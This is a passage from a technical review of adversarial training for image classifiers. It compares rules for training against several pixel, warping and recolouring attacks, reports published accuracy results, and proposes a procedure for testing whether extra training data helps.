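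2. Take a trial step for each of the three attack types. The ℓ∞ step changes every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the values that affect the loss most.
3. Move each trial image back within the limit for its own attack type.
4. Keep the trial image with the highest loss and repeat from there.
5. After the last step, train the network on the resulting image.

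The trainer can also correct an imbalance between the attacks by changing their relative step sizes. MSD requires all three attacks to add a number to each pixel value, so that one attack can continue from where another stopped. StAdv and ReColor change images in other ways, so they would be hard to include. Averaging, the maximum rule and SAT are more practical for them.

### Comparing the rules

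Both papers report union accuracy for networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The networks and attack limits differ between the papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study and dataset | Averaging (%) | Maximum (%) | SAT (%) | MSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | 34.9 | 42.1 | | 58.4 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 34.9 | | 47.0 |
| Madaan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 35.0 | 42.7 |
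| Madaan and colleagues, SVHN | 20.4 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 34.1 |

MSD has the highest union accuracy in every row. Averaging works better than the maximum rule in one of the two CIFAR-10 studies and worse in the other, so it is hard to predict which will work better for a new network.

Tuning is part of the reason. When Maini and colleagues tried many training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the maximum-rule networks had a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when tested only with gradient-based attacks, and most of the drop under the full set of attacks came from one that doesn't use gradients. Someone who tested only with gradient-based attacks could have concluded that all three rules worked well.

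MSD has better union accuracy but lower accuracy against some individual attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Madaan and colleagues, its ℓ1 accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 61.3% for averaging, although the two methods had almost the same average accuracy. SAT gave about the same union accuracy as averaging in a third of the time, 5.5 hours instead of 16.9.

The choice between the maximum and averaging rules also affects accuracy on attacks that neither network saw in training. On SVHN, the maximum-rule network was more accurate than the averaging network on ℓ2 JPEG attacks (87.0% compared with 81.2%) but much less accurate on elastic attacks (60.2% compared with 77.1%). A test limited to the training attacks would not show these differences.

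### Joint training with extra data

The self-training results of Madaan and colleagues are the best evidence that extra data and training on several attacks work well together. Their full method adds a consistency penalty to SAT, which discourages the classifier from giving different predictions for the original image, an attacked copy and a noisy copy. It also adds a small second network that learns to generate noise that makes the classifier more robust.

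| CIFAR-10 training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 86.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 5.5 |
| SAT with consistency penalty and random noise | 80.3 | 40.6 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 6.8 |
| Full method | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 8.4 |
| Full method with robust self-training | 88.7 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| ℓ∞ training only, with robust self-training | 88.9 | 54.9 | 36.0 | 59.5 | 73.5 |

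The consistency penalty raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 5.5 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 3.4 and clean accuracy by 6.3. With the extra images added, the full method was more accurate than plain SAT on clean images and against all three attacks.

Compared with ℓ∞ training on the same extra images, training on all three attacks lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 7.7 points but raised ℓ1 accuracy by 37.8 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 14.2. It took only 7% longer, because most of the time went into processing the extra images.

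Madaan and colleagues didn't test self-training with SAT alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the consistency penalty and learned noise are necessary. MultiRobustBench used SAT alone for its joint runs, and extra data also raised minimum CR there, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the penalty or the noise.

StAdv and ReColor are not pixel attacks, so the closest evidence for them comes from a spatial attack. When Madaan and colleagues added rotations and translations to the attacks used in training, accuracy against that spatial attack rose from 52.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 83.0% on SVHN, and they report that accuracy against the pixel attacks stayed similar. Their text gives the relative gains as 26.1% and 36.6%, but these accuracies imply about 31% and 28%. The improvement is large either way. However, these networks were trained without extra data,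 and StAdv can bend an image in many more ways than a rotation can.

### The elastic test

When Dai and colleagues added elastic attacks to LPIPS training, the training curves hardly changed, possibly because they used the maximum rule. Under this rule, an elastic image affects training only if its loss is higher than that of the LPIPS image. If the LPIPS attack nearly always had the higher loss, the network would have trained on almost the same images as before, and the result would be only weak evidence against this approach.

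They don't report how often each attack had the highest loss and was therefore used for training. Recording this would show whether the network was rarely trained on elastic images or was trained on them without benefit. If it was rarely trained on them, SAT might still work, because it would use elastic images in half of the batches regardless of their loss.

The test also used no extra data and included neither of the attacks on which extra data caused a marked loss, so it is weak evidence about whether adding StAdv to LPIPS training would undo the StAdv loss.

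### Variation regularisation

A defender may not know the affected attack in advance, or may want to keep it out of training as a test of unseen attacks. Variation regularisation, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses only the original training attack. Its objective is

$$\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Bigr]$$

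S(x) is the set of images the training attack may produce from x, and h gives the network's features. In most of the experiments, h is the network's final output before it is converted to probabilities. The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second term penalises the largest distance the attacker can find between the features of two altered versions of the same image, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

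Once the network answers correctly with high confidence, adversarial training changes it little, but the penalty still makes the output vary less around each image. This can help against an unseen attack only if stability under the training attack carries over to the unseen one. Dai and colleagues prove that it does between pixel attacks for certain linear models. Across hundreds of saved copies of ResNet-18 networks, they also found that copies with low variation under ℓ∞ attacks tended to have low variation under ℓ2 attacks, and vice versa. Those measurements don't cover warping or recolouring.

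The accuracies are more directly relevant because they include LPIPS training at a strength of 0.5, the setting where extra data caused the losses. The ℓ∞ attack has a strength of 8/255, and the ℓ2 attack has a strength of 1.

| LPIPS training strength | λ | StAdv (%) | ReColor (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | Union (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
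| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 3.7 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 24.9 | 85.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 71.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 72.5 |

At a training strength of 0.5, a penalty of λ = 0.1 raised StAdv accuracy by 39.1 points and ReColor accuracy by 19.7, but lowered ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy by about 7 points each. Extra data had the opposite effect on both groups of attacks, so combining it with the penalty could plausibly keep much of the benefit of each. This is a guess, because the main experiments of Dai and colleagues don't include extra data.

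Doubling the training strength to 1 without the penalty helped even more against StAdv, but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Adding the penalty at strength 0.5 gave nearly the same union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, so it seems the better option to try first. The amount matters, though, because half the penalty helped very little against StAdv. At strength 1, adding the penalty slightly lowered StAdv accuracy.

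With λ = 0.1, accuracy under ReColor is within 5 points of clean accuracy, which is high enough to justify checking for masked gradients.

The ResNet-50 in the first row, with this LPIPS training and no extra data, had only 5.8% accuracy on StAdv. If the ResNet-18 networks in the extra-data experiment started at a similar level, extra data can have lowered their StAdv accuracy by only a few percentage points, even if the relative loss was large. Their starting level may have been higher, though, because the two experiments used different networks and attack settings.

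Variation regularisation lowers clean accuracy more when the training attack is an ordinary pixel attack. For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 changes, it raised accuracy against an attacker who could use either StAdv or the training attack from 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. For a larger network trained on ℓ∞ changes, it raised the same measure from 2.3% to 25.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 13.2 points. The extra search for two distant outputs also slows each update.

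### Fine-tuning on a further attack

Retraining a network from scratch on a million extra images takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) presents E-AT, which instead takes a network that is robust to one type of pixel attack and trains it briefly on others, for as little as one epoch on ImageNet. E-AT uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks when, by a geometric argument, resisting both should also give enough ℓ2 robustness.

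Each batch uses one attack, as in SAT, but the weaker the network is against an attack, the more often E-AT chooses it. If $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are the running error rates on training images under the two attacks, the probability of choosing ℓ1 is

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

When the error rate is 60% under ℓ1 and 30% under ℓ∞, two thirds of the batches use ℓ1. Measuring the errors requires no additional attacks because it uses batches that the network is already training on.

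The same rule could in principle recover lost robustness to StAdv by alternating between LPIPS and StAdv attacks. Keeping LPIPS in the mixture should reduce the risk that the network loses its earlier robustness, and keeping the extra images should help preserve their benefit. The strength of the StAdv attack would have to be chosen carefully. If the attack is so strong that the network's error rate is 95%, compared with 30% for LPIPS, the rule would assign 76% of the batches to an attack that the network may be unable to learn to resist.

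### A procedure for testing extra data

To judge any change, the trainer needs a comparison in which only the data or the training rule differs. The second column shows which steps have direct experimental support and which follow from general reasoning.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Give every run the same number of weight updates and the same batch size. | Evidence: longer training changed robustness to unseen attacks even without extra data. |
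| 2. Train with several amounts of extra data, including none. | Evidence for ℓ∞ attacks, where a small amount hurt slightly and a large amount helped. Reasoning for other attacks. |
| 3. Choose the score before training, with a limit on the acceptable loss for each attack. | Reasoning: choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick a score that favours the preferred model. |
| 4. Select checkpoints on images that play no part in the final test. | Reasoning: selecting on the test images biases the final scores upwards. |
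| 5. Plot accuracy over a range of strengths for every attack. | Evidence: accuracy curves for models with different training data can cross. |
| 6. Repeat each run at least three times. | Evidence: results vary noticeably between runs. |
| 7. Test at least one attack that played no part in training or selection. | Evidence: two training rules differed by 17 points on an unseen elastic attack. |

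For the third step, the framework of Dai and colleagues allows a separate threshold for each attack, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. A trainer might accept extra data if it raises average robust accuracy and does not lower accuracy against any attack by more than 2 points. The limit depends on what the model is for.

The fourth step is harder with generated images. If the image generator was fitted to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, holding some of them back for validation isn't enough, because the generated images may resemble the ones held back. A simple solution is to split the 10,000 test images, using half to select checkpoints and half for the final scores. With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

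Variation between runs can be larger than that. In the three-run averages of Madaan and colleagues, the standard deviation was often below 1 point but reached 4.1 for one network on SVHN. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance could then easily explain a loss of 1 point, but not a loss of 10.

The attack used in the last step should be similar to the affected one, but not nearly identical. If StAdv is now part of the training, elastic attacks are a reasonable choice, since both warp the image. The MultiRobustBench website also includes snow, fog and Gabor-noise attacks that don't count towards its ranking. If the trainer changes the model because of a poor result on the reserved attack, that attack has become part of the selection, and the next version needs a different one.
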